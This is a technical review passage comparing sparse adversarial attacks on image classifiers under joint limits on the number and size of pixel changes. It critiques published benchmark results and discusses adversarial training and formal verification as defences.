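On ImageNet, the homotopy attack changed about 1% of the entries, a quarter as many as GreedyFool, but took seven times as long. Its 900 ImageNet attacks would take more than five days if run one after another, compared with about 18 hours for GreedyFool. The number of entries it changed varied only moderately with the target label, averaging 2,399 for the easiest of the nine labels for each image and 3,065 for the hardest.

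The comparison with GreedyFool is the fairest because both attacks enforced the cap on every image, whereas SAPF and StrAttack met it only on average. SAPF and StrAttack also have objectives that discourage large changes, so they tend to spread the perturbation over many entries. This partly explains their high counts, which aren't simply a sign of poor search.

Untargeted attacks needed far fewer changes. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the homotopy attack changed 387 entries on average, compared with 1,128 for GreedyFool and 2,063 for SAPF. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 72, 116 and 352, respectively.

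The homotopy attack's advantage over GreedyFool was larger on a stronger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 93% accuracy. In targeted attacks, GreedyFool changed an average of 289 entries on the small network and 668 on the ResNet-18, while the homotopy attack changed 165 and 248. Zhu and colleagues conclude that greedy attacks fall further behind as networks get stronger, though two networks are little evidence for a trend.

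### Which parts made the difference?

The ablation compared the full attack with two simpler versions. One lowers the penalty in stages but without the limit on new entries or the push. The other has no stages and finds a workable λ by binary search. All three reached 100% success in targeted attacks.

| Version | Entries changed, CIFAR-10 | Entries changed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| nmAPG with a search for λ | 283 | 13,582 |
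| Stages only | 223 | 16,343 |
| Stages with both controls | 168 | 2,889 |

Lowering the penalty in stages helped on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. There, the version with stages alone changed more entries than the simple search for λ, and more than GreedyFool had in the main comparison. The attack's advantage on ImageNet therefore depends on the two controls. Zhu and colleagues removed both at once, so it is unclear which matters more.

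The ablation also helps to interpret the finding that most changed entries are near the cap. In the main tests, the homotopy attack's average change was 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.041 on ImageNet. Because no change could exceed 0.05, at least 93% of the changed entries on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet must have moved by more than half the cap.

The underuse test pushes the perturbation whenever the average change is too low, so the design itself could produce the high averages. This seems largely true on ImageNet, where the average was only 0.021 without the controls. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.045 without them, so the changes were already close to the cap.

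Zhu and colleagues take the high averages as a sign that replacing the count with the l1 norm may not suit these attacks. They expected an attack that changes fewer entries to need a larger total change. On CIFAR-10, the homotopy attack did need a larger total than SAPF, 7.96 compared with 7.49. But on ImageNet it had the smallest total of the four attacks, 112, compared with 117 for SAPF and 291 for GreedyFool.

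### StrAttack: a penalty on blocks

StrAttack penalises changes to blocks of neighbouring pixels instead of single entries. On ImageNet, each block is 13 by 13 pixels, or 507 entries across the three colour channels. The attack minimises the loss plus two penalties, one on the sum of the squared changes and one on the sum of the blocks' Euclidean norms.

Zhu and colleagues write that StrAttack doesn't control the largest change, but Xu and colleagues do include a hard cap ε in their formulation. Like SAPF, StrAttack uses ADMM. One copy of the perturbation deals with the cap and the image range by clipping, and another deals with the blocks. If a block has Euclidean norm n, the attack multiplies all its changes by

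max(0, 1 − τ/(ρn)),

where τ is the weight of the block penalty and ρ controls how strongly the copies pull together. With τ/ρ = 0.3, a block of norm 0.2 goes to zero, while one of norm 0.5 shrinks to 40% of its size.

This shrinking is the main difference from the homotopy attack's rule, which leaves a surviving entry at its full clipped value. It discourages large changes even in surviving blocks. The cap is also enforced exactly only in the copy that is clipped, so the other copies can exceed it until they all agree.

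In Xu and colleagues' own ImageNet tests, StrAttack changed an average of 52,328 entries, enough to fill 103 blocks, and its largest change averaged 0.075. These figures are close to those from the later comparison by Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that they ran StrAttack properly.

Xu and colleagues also describe a refinement that resets very small changes to zero, then optimises the sizes of the remaining changes again under the cap, without changing any other pixels. They tested it on an adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The attack succeeded on 10% of images at a cap of 0.3 and 99% at 0.4, about the same as two attacks that limit only the size of each change. It changed 279 pixels on average, while the other two changed 654 and 723.

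Cutting down a dense perturbation afterwards doesn't work nearly as well. Xu and colleagues took perturbations from the C&W attack, which minimises the Euclidean norm, and kept only the largest changes, matching the number StrAttack made. Only 6.7% of the reduced perturbations still fooled the classifier.

The homotopy attack can also select whole blocks of entries, keeping a block if the total gain in it exceeds 2λ/L. If each block is a single RGB pixel, the penalty counts pixels instead of entries. With larger blocks, Zhu and colleagues reported 100% success on ImageNet by changing 7,711 entries in about 9 of 423 blocks.

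Heshmati and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the block version on CIFAR-10 in 2025. It succeeded on 63% of images in untargeted attacks and 51% when the target was the least likely label, with average times of 199 and 581 seconds. They considered it too slow to try on ImageNet. They were testing a competitor to their own attack, and a different time limit or different settings could explain part of the gap.

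### ATOS: a smooth count and a soft cap

The attack that Heshmati and colleagues proposed, ATOS, also works in stages, but it changes the shape of the penalty as well as its weight. Before weighting, the penalty for each pixel is

1 − exp(−q/(2σ²)),

where q is the sum of the squared changes in the pixel's three channels. (This σ is unrelated to Croce and Hein's σ-map.) As σ shrinks, the penalty comes closer to an exact count. In most tests, the attack halves σ after every 200 steps. The penalty's weight is proportional to σ², so each halving also cuts the weight to a quarter. For a pixel with one changed channel, the unweighted penalty develops like this:

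| σ | Penalty for a change of 0.05 | Penalty for a change of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 0.025 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 0.0125 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

At first, the penalty behaves like the sum of the squared changes and mainly discourages large ones. Later, a change of 0.05 adds almost as much to the penalty as any larger change, so the attack can lower the penalty more by undoing a pixel's change than by shrinking it. Gradient steps leave many changes close to zero, and these become exactly zero only when the attack rounds to multiples of 1/255 at the end.

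Heshmati and colleagues prove that the penalty is convex when σ is large enough, which for pixels means at least √3 times the largest change. They start the search with σ in that range. However, the network's loss isn't convex, so the search can still end in a poor local minimum.

ATOS replaces the hard cap with a second penalty, a smooth approximation of the largest change. The penalty's gradient reduces only the entries very close to the maximum. With the setting that Heshmati and colleagues used, the gradient for an entry 0.001 below the largest is less than a ten-thousandth of the gradient for the largest entry.

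The soft penalty controls the average size of the largest change better than its size on individual images. In untargeted attacks on the small CIFAR-10 network, ATOS changed 48 pixels on average, compared with 113 for PGD0 with a cap. The largest change averaged 0.032 for both, but its standard deviation was 0.016 for ATOS and 0.005 for PGD0. ATOS therefore made much larger changes to some images than to others, which could partly explain why it changed fewer pixels.

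Heshmati and colleagues used a preset threshold in these tests, although they present ATOS as not needing one. To keep the comparison fair, they clipped every change to twice a chosen value, which capped each change at 0.06 for the untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks.

ATOS also needs tuning. Heshmati and colleagues chose the weights of the loss and the two penalties by grid search. If an attack fails, they increase the weight of the loss and start again from the original image.

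### σ-zero: no penalty weight, but no tight cap

Cinà and colleagues removed the penalty weight from σ-zero, their untargeted attack of 2025. For a perturbation of d entries, it minimises

margin, cut off at zero + 1 if the label is still correct + (1/d) Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ).

The last term is a smooth count divided by d, so it lies between 0 and 1. An unsuccessful perturbation scores at least 1 and a successful one less than 1, so a successful perturbation always ranks ahead of an unsuccessful one and λ is unnecessary.

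On its own, the smooth count leads the attack to change every entry slightly. After each step, σ-zero therefore sets all changes smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the current perturbation fools the classifier, and falls when it doesn't.

This works very well when the only limit on each change is that the values stay within the valid image range. On a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet, σ-zero changed a median of five entries, compared with 12 for the l0 version of FMN, and took 1.2 seconds per image. With at most 100 changed entries, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD.

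Adding a tight cap on the size of each change would take more than an extra clipping step, because at ε = 0.05 the initial threshold of 0.3 would erase every change. The threshold falls by about 0.01 per step at first, so the attack would make no progress for roughly 25 steps.

The larger problem would come after the first success, because the threshold τ selects entries by the size of their changes, and all changes at the cap are the same size. As τ rose, it could remove the smaller changes, but it would keep every change at the cap until it passed 0.05, then erase them all. A capped version could instead rank entries by their gains, which still differ when the clipped changes are equal. The smooth count would also need adjusting, because with the published setting of σ = 0.001, it counts a change of 0.3 as 0.99 but a change of 0.05 as only 0.71.

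## How do success rates change as each limit tightens?

For a perfect attack, the success rate at a limit of k changed pixels is the share of images that need k or fewer changes. Lowering k excludes images that need more, and lowering the limit on the size of each change raises the number of changes each image needs. The success rate therefore falls fastest when many images need about k changes, and it barely falls while k is far above what most images need.

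The fullest grid of such rates comes from tests of SAIF, the Frank-Wolfe attack with a separate mask and magnitudes. Imtiaz and colleagues attacked two standard ImageNet networks from 2015, Inception-v3 (77.9% accuracy) and ResNet-50 (74.9%), and report using 5,000 validation images. They set the cap at 255/255 (no cap), 100/255 or 10/255 and tried five values of k, which counts entries, at each cap. The rates below come from their 2022 preprint, published as a journal article in 2025. These rates describe two old networks and can't be carried over to current models.

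### Tightening the cap at a fixed count

In the targeted attacks, the target label was random. With k fixed at 2,000, or 0.75% of the entries, the success rates were:

| Attack | Network | No cap | 100/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 44.8% |
| Homotopy attack | Inception-v3 | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| GreedyFool | Inception-v3 | 87.8% | 25.4% | 1.4% |
| SAIF | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
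| GreedyFool | ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 44.1% | 18.4% |

On Inception-v3, two attacks still succeeded on every image at 100/255, so a successful perturbation always existed. GreedyFool's success rate fell from 87.8% to 25.4% as the limit tightened to that level, so the drop must come from its search. At 10/255, the homotopy attack succeeded on 30.1% of images, so at least that share was vulnerable. GreedyFool found a perturbation for fewer than one in twenty of the vulnerable images.

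At k = 2,000, SAIF scored 100% with the cap at either 255/255 or 100/255 because it was allowed more changes than it needed. With smaller budgets, the lower cap reduced its success rate. On Inception-v3, the rate fell from 84.0% to 66.3% at k = 200, and from 56.0% to 21.7% at k = 100.

The circular-pattern tests by Zhong and Liu produced a curve of the same shape. Their ensemble's success rate fell slowly at first as they lowered the cap, then steeply between 16/255 and 8/255.

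### Tightening the count at a fixed cap

The same targeted attacks, now with the cap fixed at 10/255, gave these rates:

| Attack | Network | k = 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Inception-v3 | 100% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Homotopy attack | Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 69.6% | 58.3% | 30.1% | 0% |
| GreedyFool | Inception-v3 | 9.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
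| SAIF | ResNet-50 | 100% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| GreedyFool | ResNet-50 | 47.5% | 39.1% | 30.1% | 18.4% | 5.6% |

On Inception-v3, SAIF's success rate fell only 10 points when k was reduced from 5,000 to 3,000, but another 45 points when k was reduced to 2,000. ResNet-50 showed no similarly sharp drop in this range, and SAIF still succeeded on 60% of images with 1,000 entries.

One way to compare the two limits is to estimate how many entries an attack must change to succeed on half of the images. For SAIF's targeted attack on Inception-v3, linear interpolation between the tested budgets gives about 160 entries with a cap of 100/255 and about 2,100 with a cap of 10/255. Cutting the cap to a tenth multiplied the number of entries by about 13. In the linear model, this factor must be at least ten, because each additional entry has a gradient no larger than those before it.

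In 2022, Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff between the two limits with AutoAdversary, an attack designed to change as few entries as possible. It succeeded on every ImageNet image at both caps they tried on the size of each change. It changed 5,592 entries on average at a cap of 8/255 and 12,855 at 4/255, so halving the cap multiplied the count by 2.3.

### Untargeted attacks

Untargeted attacks, which need only cause some wrong label, can work within much tighter limits than targeted attacks, which must produce a specific one. On Inception-v3, with k = 1,000 and each change capped at 10/255, SAIF succeeded on 89.0% of images in untargeted attacks and 14.3% in targeted ones.

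The untargeted tests also included more competitors. Only one budget, k = 200, appears at all three caps:

| Attack | Inception-v3: no cap | 100/255 | 10/255 | ResNet-50: no cap | 100/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | 100% | 100% | 10.2% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| GreedyFool | 62.9% | 45.1% | 8.8% | 72.3% | 61.7% | 18.8% |
| SparseFool | 32.1% | 48.9% | 4.2% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 12.0% |
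| SA-MOO | 39.5% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 60.9% | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| PGD0 | 7.8% | 6.9% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 14.5% | 11.3% |

Imtiaz and colleagues mark PGD0 as a black-box attack, but Croce and Hein designed it to use the model's gradients. SA-MOO is a black-box attack, so its lower success rates partly reflect that it has less access to the model. Williams and Li designed SA-MOO without a limit on the size of each change, so Imtiaz and colleagues must have adapted it for these tests.

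SAIF's lead over other attacks depends heavily on the limits. On Inception-v3 with a cap of 10/255, its success rate was 1.2 times the best competitor's at k = 200, 2.2 times at k = 1,000 and 1.2 times at k = 3,000. Nearly every attack fails under very tight limits and nearly every attack works under loose ones, so the difference looks largest when measured as a ratio at intermediate limits. The paper's introduction says SAIF outperforms other attacks "by a large margin" under tight limits, which fits the results at intermediate limits better than those at the tightest or loosest ones.

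How robust a network appears also depends on the attack. At k = 1,000 and 10/255 on Inception-v3, PGD0 failed on 89% of the images, while SAIF failed on 11%.

### The same total change, spread thin or concentrated

The largest total change a joint budget allows is k, the maximum number of changed pixels, multiplied by the cap on each change. A hundred changes of 100/255 and a thousand changes of 10/255 have the same total, so comparing their success rates shows the effect of concentrating a perturbation without making it larger.

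In the linear model, a few large changes work at least as well as many small ones with the same total, because they put the whole total on the entries with the largest gradients. In the eight-entry example from earlier, changing two entries by 0.2 gains 3.6, while changing four by 0.1 gains 2.9. SAIF's untargeted results on Inception-v3 match this pattern, but those of SparseFool and GreedyFool show the opposite. In each cell below, the first figure is for a few large changes and the second is for many small ones.

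| Entries at 100/255, and at 10/255 | SAIF | SparseFool | GreedyFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, and 200 | 28.9%, 10.2% | 3.4%, 4.2% | 3.8%, 8.8% |
| 50, and 500 | 60.3%, 52.4% | 10.0%, 14.2% | 10.2%, 22.6% |
| 100, and 1,000 | 90.0%, 89.0% | 27.5%, 38.9% | 23.2%, 40.5% |
| 200, and 2,000 | 100%, 90.0% | 48.9%, 67.9% | 45.1%, 65.1% |

On ResNet-50, SparseFool and GreedyFool do better with many small changes than with fewer large ones by an even wider margin. SparseFool succeeded on 19.6% of the images with 100 large changes and on 69.5% with 1,000 small ones. SAIF was less consistent. It did better with 200 small changes (50.0%) than with 20 large ones (41.3%), but better with 50 large changes (79.3%) than with 500 small ones (73.1%), and it reached 100% both ways at the largest total change.

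The pattern for SparseFool and GreedyFool is probably real, because the medians that Dong and colleagues published for both attacks in 2020 also show it. When they lowered the cap on each pixel's change from 100/255 to 10/255 on ImageNet, the median number of changed pixels rose 6.5-fold for SparseFool and 5.4-fold for GreedyFool. If concentrating the same total change in fewer pixels worked at least as well as spreading it out, both medians would have risen at least tenfold.

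Nobody has tested why these attacks depart from the linear prediction, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, which cuts some large changes short. If values are spread evenly over this range and the direction that helps the attack is up as often as down, an entry can move by 80 steps on average under a cap of 100, and by 9.8 steps under a cap of 10. A hundred large changes therefore add up to about 8,000 steps instead of the nominal 10,000, while a thousand small ones reach 9,800. This 18% gap between large and small changes affects every attack. A good search can reduce it by choosing entries with enough room to move, but SparseFool's ranking doesn't account for this room.

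Large changes also make the approximations behind an attack less reliable. SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, for example, assumes that the decision boundary is flat. 100 changes of 100 steps and 1,000 changes of 10 steps add up to the same total, but the first set moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1,000 steps and the second only 316. The flat approximation is less likely to hold over three times the distance.

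GreedyFool is also at a disadvantage with small sets, because at both of these caps its batches grow by one pixel per round. After it selects 36 pixels, the last batch of eight is 22% of the total, compared with 7% for the last batch of 26 at 351 pixels. A surplus of up to one batch therefore matters more when the budget is small, although the removal stage can undo some of it.

SAIF's agreement with the linear model is weaker evidence than it looks, because its fractional mask may have changed more than k entries. If it did, the limits actually in effect were the cap on each change and a total change of k times the cap. That total is 10,000 steps of 1/255 both for k = 1,000 with a cap of 10/255 and for k = 100 with a cap of 100/255. The second budget has the higher cap, so it allows every perturbation that the first allows. A perfect search would therefore do at least as well with the second,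 more concentrated budget, whatever the network's gradients are like. A true limit on the number of changed entries gives no such guarantee, because a perturbation that makes 1,000 small changes isn't allowed when k = 100.

The homotopy attack does count its changes, but in its targeted results on Inception-v3, neither few large changes nor many small ones worked better consistently. It succeeded on 9.0% of images with 100 large changes, compared with none with 1,000 small ones. With 200 large changes it succeeded on 18.3%, compared with 30.1% with 2,000 small ones. The grid therefore doesn't show whether the best possible joint attack would make few large changes or many small ones.

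### Rates that no perfect search could produce

Raising the cap at the same k can't weaken the best possible attack, but a particular attack can still do worse. Imtiaz and colleagues' ImageNet results allow 80 comparisons between a cap of 100/255 and no cap for the same attack, network and k. In 11 of them, the attack did worse without the cap. These cases involved SparseFool, PGD0, SA-MOO and the homotopy attack, but not SAIF or GreedyFool.

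The largest reversal is SparseFool's at k = 200 on Inception-v3, where its success rate is 32.1% uncapped and 48.9% with a cap of 100/255. The uncapped rate is 32.14% at both k = 100 and k = 200. It had doubled between k = 50 and k = 100, so it would be odd if raising the limit to 200 fooled no more images. Someone may have copied the k = 100 figure into the k = 200 column. On ResNet-50, SparseFool's reversals are about 2 points each, small enough to come from its search taking a different path under a different cap.

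Shirian and colleagues also found such reversals in their 2026 l1 experiments, but they tested whether repeated runs would remove them. Imtiaz and colleagues' grid has one figure per setting and no measure of spread.

Other entries suggest that a competing attack, the homotopy attack, wasn't working on ResNet-50. Its success rate there is 0% in all 15 targeted settings, including one that allowed 2,000 changes of any size, where GreedyFool reached 96.2%. On Inception-v3, the homotopy attack reached 100%. The most likely cause is a fault in the set-up. For example, the Keras versions of the two networks expect pixel values on different scales, and an attack written for one scale could fail completely on the other. Whatever the cause, these zeros aren't evidence of how well the homotopy attack performs on ResNet-50.

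PGD0's results on ResNet-50 are suspicious in the opposite way, because they barely change with the budget. They stay between 11.2% and 14.8% in all 15 settings, while SparseFool's range from 1.4% to 95.6%. PGD0's narrow range suggests that about 11% of the images counted as successes from the start, perhaps because the network already misclassified them, and that the attack added almost none. PGD0 needs a step size matched to the cap and the number of entries, so a fixed step size could have failed in all 15 settings.

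With ten changes of up to 100/255 on Inception-v3, SAIF succeeded on no images, compared with 0.8% for SparseFool, 2.4% for GreedyFool and 4.7% for SA-MOO. On ResNet-50 with the same limits, SAIF succeeded on 20.4% of images and SA-MOO on 29.9%. The other attacks' results show that SAIF missed images that were vulnerable at this budget. With 20 changes on Inception-v3, SAIF's rate rose to 28.9%, so the failure is confined to the smallest budget.

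The number of images behind the rates is also unclear. With 5,000 images, rates could differ by as little as 0.02 points. Yet all 90 of the ImageNet rates for SparseFool and GreedyFool are within 0.01 points of a rate possible with 501 images, such as 32.14% (161 of 501) or 48.90% (245 of 501). SAIF's rates don't follow this pattern. It seems that Imtiaz and colleagues tested those two attacks on about 500 images and SAIF on a different number. A rate near 50% from 501 images has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is too small to explain SparseFool's 17-point reversal but large enough to make close comparisons uncertain, such as SAIF's 10.2% against GreedyFool's 8.8% in the tightest setting.

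The CIFAR-10 results, on a VGG-16 network, fail another consistency check. With 30 changes of up to 10/255, SAIF's untargeted version succeeded on 90.3% of images, so each of those images has at least one wrong label within reach. Because there are nine wrong labels, a perfect search for a randomly chosen target should succeed on at least a ninth of 90.3%, or 10.0%, of images. SAIF's targeted version succeeded on 5.5%. Either it missed almost half of the possible successes, or the untargeted rate is too high.

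The untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 are also strangely flat. SAIF succeeded on 91.2% of images with a single change of any size and on 94.1% with 100 changes of up to 10/255. With ten classes, a random label is wrong 90% of the time, so a scoring error that compared predictions with the wrong labels would produce a similar minimum rate. Extra entries left in the mask could also explain the flat rates. Neither explanation has been checked, but we can learn little about the effect of tightening k from rates that barely depend on it.

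### Comparing the baselines with their inventors' results

No independent group seems to have repeated SAIF's ImageNet grid, but some of the competing attacks have results elsewhere on the same network. Those results give a rough check on whether Imtiaz and colleagues ran the competing attacks properly.

In Imtiaz and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, the homotopy attack worked about as well as its inventors, Zhu and colleagues, had reported. Zhu and colleagues needed to change 2,706 entries on average for a targeted attack, with each change capped at 12.75/255. Imtiaz and colleagues found that the attack needed about 2,700 entries to succeed on half of the images, with a slightly tighter cap. The two counts aren't the same measure, since the first is an average and the second is the number needed for a 50% success rate.

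GreedyFool did worse in the SAIF comparison than its inventors' results imply. With each change capped at 10/255, Dong and colleagues reported a median of 222.5 changed pixels for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. At three entries per pixel, GreedyFool should succeed on half of the images with at most 668 entries. In the SAIF comparison, it succeeded on 22.6% with 500 entries and on only 40.5% with 1,000. Without a cap, Dong and colleagues' median of 27 pixels implies 50% success within 81 entries, but Imtiaz and colleagues measured 35.3% at 100. Different images or settings could explain the gap, but SAIF's advantage over GreedyFool would probably shrink if both attacks performed at their best.

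The untargeted comparison also leaves out the homotopy attack, SAIF's closest competitor in the targeted comparison. Zhu and colleagues' untargeted version changed an average of 387 entries on Inception-v3 at 12.75/255. SAIF needed about 480 entries to succeed on half of the images at 10/255. If the count rises at least in inverse proportion to the cap, the homotopy attack would need an average of 490 or more at 10/255. On these figures the two attacks are roughly equal, so SAIF's large lead in the untargeted comparison is only over weaker methods.

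Other groups got mixed results with PGD0 and SAPF. Li and colleagues also found that PGD0 fell far short of 100% on ImageNet, and they couldn't get SAPF's official code to converge there. Zhu and colleagues got SAPF to succeed on every image, but only by changing far more entries than Imtiaz and colleagues' grid allows. But PGD0 beat SAIF in Zhong and Liu's CIFAR-10 tests, so the ranking of the attacks in that grid may depend on how much effort went into tuning each one.

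### Run times

SAIF is also advertised as fast. Imtiaz and colleagues timed the attacks on ImageNet, and Zhu and colleagues had timed three of them a year earlier.

| Attack | Seconds per image, Imtiaz and colleagues | Seconds per targeted attack, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 1.46 | – |
| GreedyFool | 1.7 | 71 |
| TSAA | 1.8 | – |
| SAIF | 15 | – |
| SparseFool | 20 | – |
| SA-MOO | 56 | – |
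| SAPF | 1,142 | 1,590 |
| Homotopy attack | 1,500 | 517 |

TSAA trains a generator network to produce sparse perturbations. In the targeted test on Inception-v3 with no cap on the size of each change, it beat GreedyFool from k = 600 upwards and reached 100% success at k = 2,000. With each change capped at 10/255, its untargeted success rate on Inception-v3 was 0% at every pixel budget.

Imtiaz and colleagues say that GreedyFool and TSAA each need more than seven days of training on one GPU for every network attacked, which offsets the speed of their attacks. With seven days of training, GreedyFool would save time overall compared with SAIF only after about 45,000 images. But according to Dong and colleagues, training GreedyFool's visibility map doesn't involve the classifier under attack, so one round of training should work for every target. An attacker can also run GreedyFool without the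 map.

SAPF and the homotopy attack take many minutes per image in both sets of timings, but the two sets differ on which is faster, and their times for GreedyFool differ by a factor of 40. Imtiaz and colleagues measured SAIF as 100 times as fast as the homotopy attack. The ratio falls to about 34 with Zhu and colleagues' time for the homotopy attack, which came from different hardware and software. At 1,500 seconds per image, the homotopy attack would take one GPU 87 days to attack 5,000 images at a single cap, while SAIF would take 21 hours for each combination of k and cap.

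### Models from 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published success rates for attacks under both limits on models released in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies cap only one of the two quantities, and some try to reduce the other without capping it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests models that caption images and answer questions about them. It caps each change at 4/255 or 8/255 but reports no limit on the number of changed pixels. *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* describes an attack that limits the number of changed pixels and makes the changes as small as it can, so the largest change may differ from image to image.

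Shirian and colleagues' experiments come closest in method, but they limit the total change instead of the number of changed pixels, and their networks are several years old. It is therefore still unknown how fast success falls on a current image model when k and the cap tighten together. The 2022 grid has too many faults in its baselines to predict this.

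## What can adversarial training and formal verification do against these attacks?

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step and trains the classifier on the altered images to make successful perturbations rarer. In formal verification, a program called a verifier leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for a proof that no permitted perturbation can change the label of a given image.

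### Training against one limit or two

In the most direct test of adversarial training under both limits, Croce and Hein (2019) compared five classifiers on each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The test limited the size of each change with the σ-map instead of a uniform cap. One classifier was trained only on ordinary images. The other four were each trained on images altered by a different type of attack: l-infinity, l2 (which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation), PGD0 with 20 pixels, and σ-PGD. On CIFAR-10, σ-PGD could change up to 120 pixels in training, with κ = 0.6.

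They then attacked each classifier on 500 test images. Four attacks limited only the number of changed pixels, and two, σ-PGD and the σ-map version of CornerSearch, also used the σ-map to limit the size of each change. For the σ-map tests, κ was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on MNIST. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy, in per cent, under any single attack.

| Attack used in training | CIFAR-10, clean images | 10 pixels, any colour | 100 pixels, σ-map | MNIST, clean images | 15 pixels, any value | 50 pixels, σ-map |
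|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.4 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 99.2 | 3.6 | 49.2 |
| l-infinity | 79.9 | 10.8 | 50.4 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 88.2 |
| l2 | 80.4 | 13.8 | 53.2 | 99.0 | 34.0 | 80.2 |
| PGD0 | 82.3 | 46.0 | 34.6 | 96.4 | 39.8 | 57.8 |
| σ-PGD | 76.2 | 5.6 | 62.8 | 99.3 | 9.4 | 93.6 |

Training on σ-map attacks raised robust accuracy against them on CIFAR-10 from 27.6% to 62.8%, but barely helped against attacks that change ten pixels to any colour. Training with PGD0 helped mainly against the ten-pixel attacks. Neither kind of training covers the other kind of attack, because a σ-map attack can make a hundred faint changes, which exceeds PGD0 training's budget of 20 pixels, and changing ten pixels to any colour can exceed the σ-map's limits on the size of each change.

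Training against l-infinity attacks carried over much better to σ-map attacks than to unrestricted pixel attacks, probably because l-infinity and σ-map attacks both make small changes. On MNIST, the accuracy of the classifier trained this way was 88.2% under the σ-map attack but 0% when 15 pixels could change without restriction. Ordinary l-infinity training therefore gives considerable protection against faint changes, even though it doesn't limit the number of changed pixels.

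The σ-trained CIFAR-10 classifier lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, while the MNIST one lost none. The table's results come from only 500 test images, too few to tell whether l-infinity or l2 training works better on CIFAR-10.

Without a magnitude limit, CornerSearch beat the gradient attack PGD0 on all five CIFAR-10 classifiers but on only two MNIST classifiers. The clean reversal in PGD0's favour under the σ-map therefore holds only for CIFAR-10.

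Another MNIST result casts doubt on the gains from training. The classifier trained with PGD0 had a robust accuracy of 74.6% against PGD0, but only 39.8% against CornerSearch. It had learned to resist the attack used in its training much better than other attacks with the same budget. The σ-trained classifiers have not been tested against a stronger attack, so their robust accuracies of 62.8% and 93.6% could also be too high.

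### Training with a stronger attack

Sparse-PGD finds successful perturbations in few iterations, which makes it practical for training. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models against l0 Bounded Adversarial Perturbations*, ran it for 20 iterations per image and changed three things:

- For each batch of images, the program picks the sparse or the unprojected gradient at random, which costs no more than using one of them throughout.
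- The pixel budget is larger in training than in testing.
- The scores that select the pixels are reset only after ten iterations without a change of selection, instead of three, because frequent resets waste a short run.

The attack was used both in plain adversarial training and in TRADES, which lowers the loss on clean images while penalising differences between the model's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of each image.

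They measured the result with Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two Sparse-PGD versions and Sparse-RS. It runs the three attacks in turn with fixed settings, for up to 10,000 iterations each, and each tries only the images that the previous ones failed on.

Zhong and Liu report these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 20 pixels. The first network is a ResNet-18 and the others are PreActResNet-18s.

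| Training | Clean images | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES with PGD0 | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| plain, with Sparse-PGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| TRADES with Sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

All of these figures come from training and testing with no limit on the size of each change, so they don't directly measure robustness to attacks that limit both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change.

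Testing with a single attack can make a network look more robust than it is. The network trained with PGD0 has a robust accuracy of 61.1% against PGD0 but only 4.5% against the ensemble. The best network's robust accuracy is also about 20 points higher against Sparse-PGD than against Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to *gradient masking*, where successful perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them.

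### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Even the ensemble's figures are too high. Zhong and Liu also used two square patches of 3 by 3 pixels to attack a network trained against scattered pixels, which left it with a robust accuracy of 46.7%. The patches cover at most 18 pixels, so a budget of 20 freely chosen pixels permits every such attack, although Zhong and Liu present the result as a failure to resist an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. Assuming that this is the TRADES network from the table, as its identical clean accuracy suggests, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, not 61.7%.

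The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100. A network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 61.2% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could choose any 200 pixels. What appears to be the same network kept only 10.0% against two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which also cover at most 200 pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack must therefore have missed successful perturbations for about half of the 500 test images. Restricting the attack to patches made the search easier because there were far fewer positions to choose from.

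A successful attack proves that a classifier can be fooled on an image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered version and see the wrong label. Since a failed attack only rules out the perturbations it tried, attacks give an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower.

Checking every perturbation is possible only in tiny cases. A greyscale MNIST image has 784 pixels with 255 alternative values each, so there are 199,920 ways to change one pixel and about 2.6 × 10²⁴ ways to change five.

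A practical proof instead needs a lower bound on the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) that holds for every permitted perturbation at once. A bound above zero proves that the label can't change, but a bound below zero is inconclusive, because the true minimum margin may still be positive.

### FocusBranch: prove what is easy, split the rest

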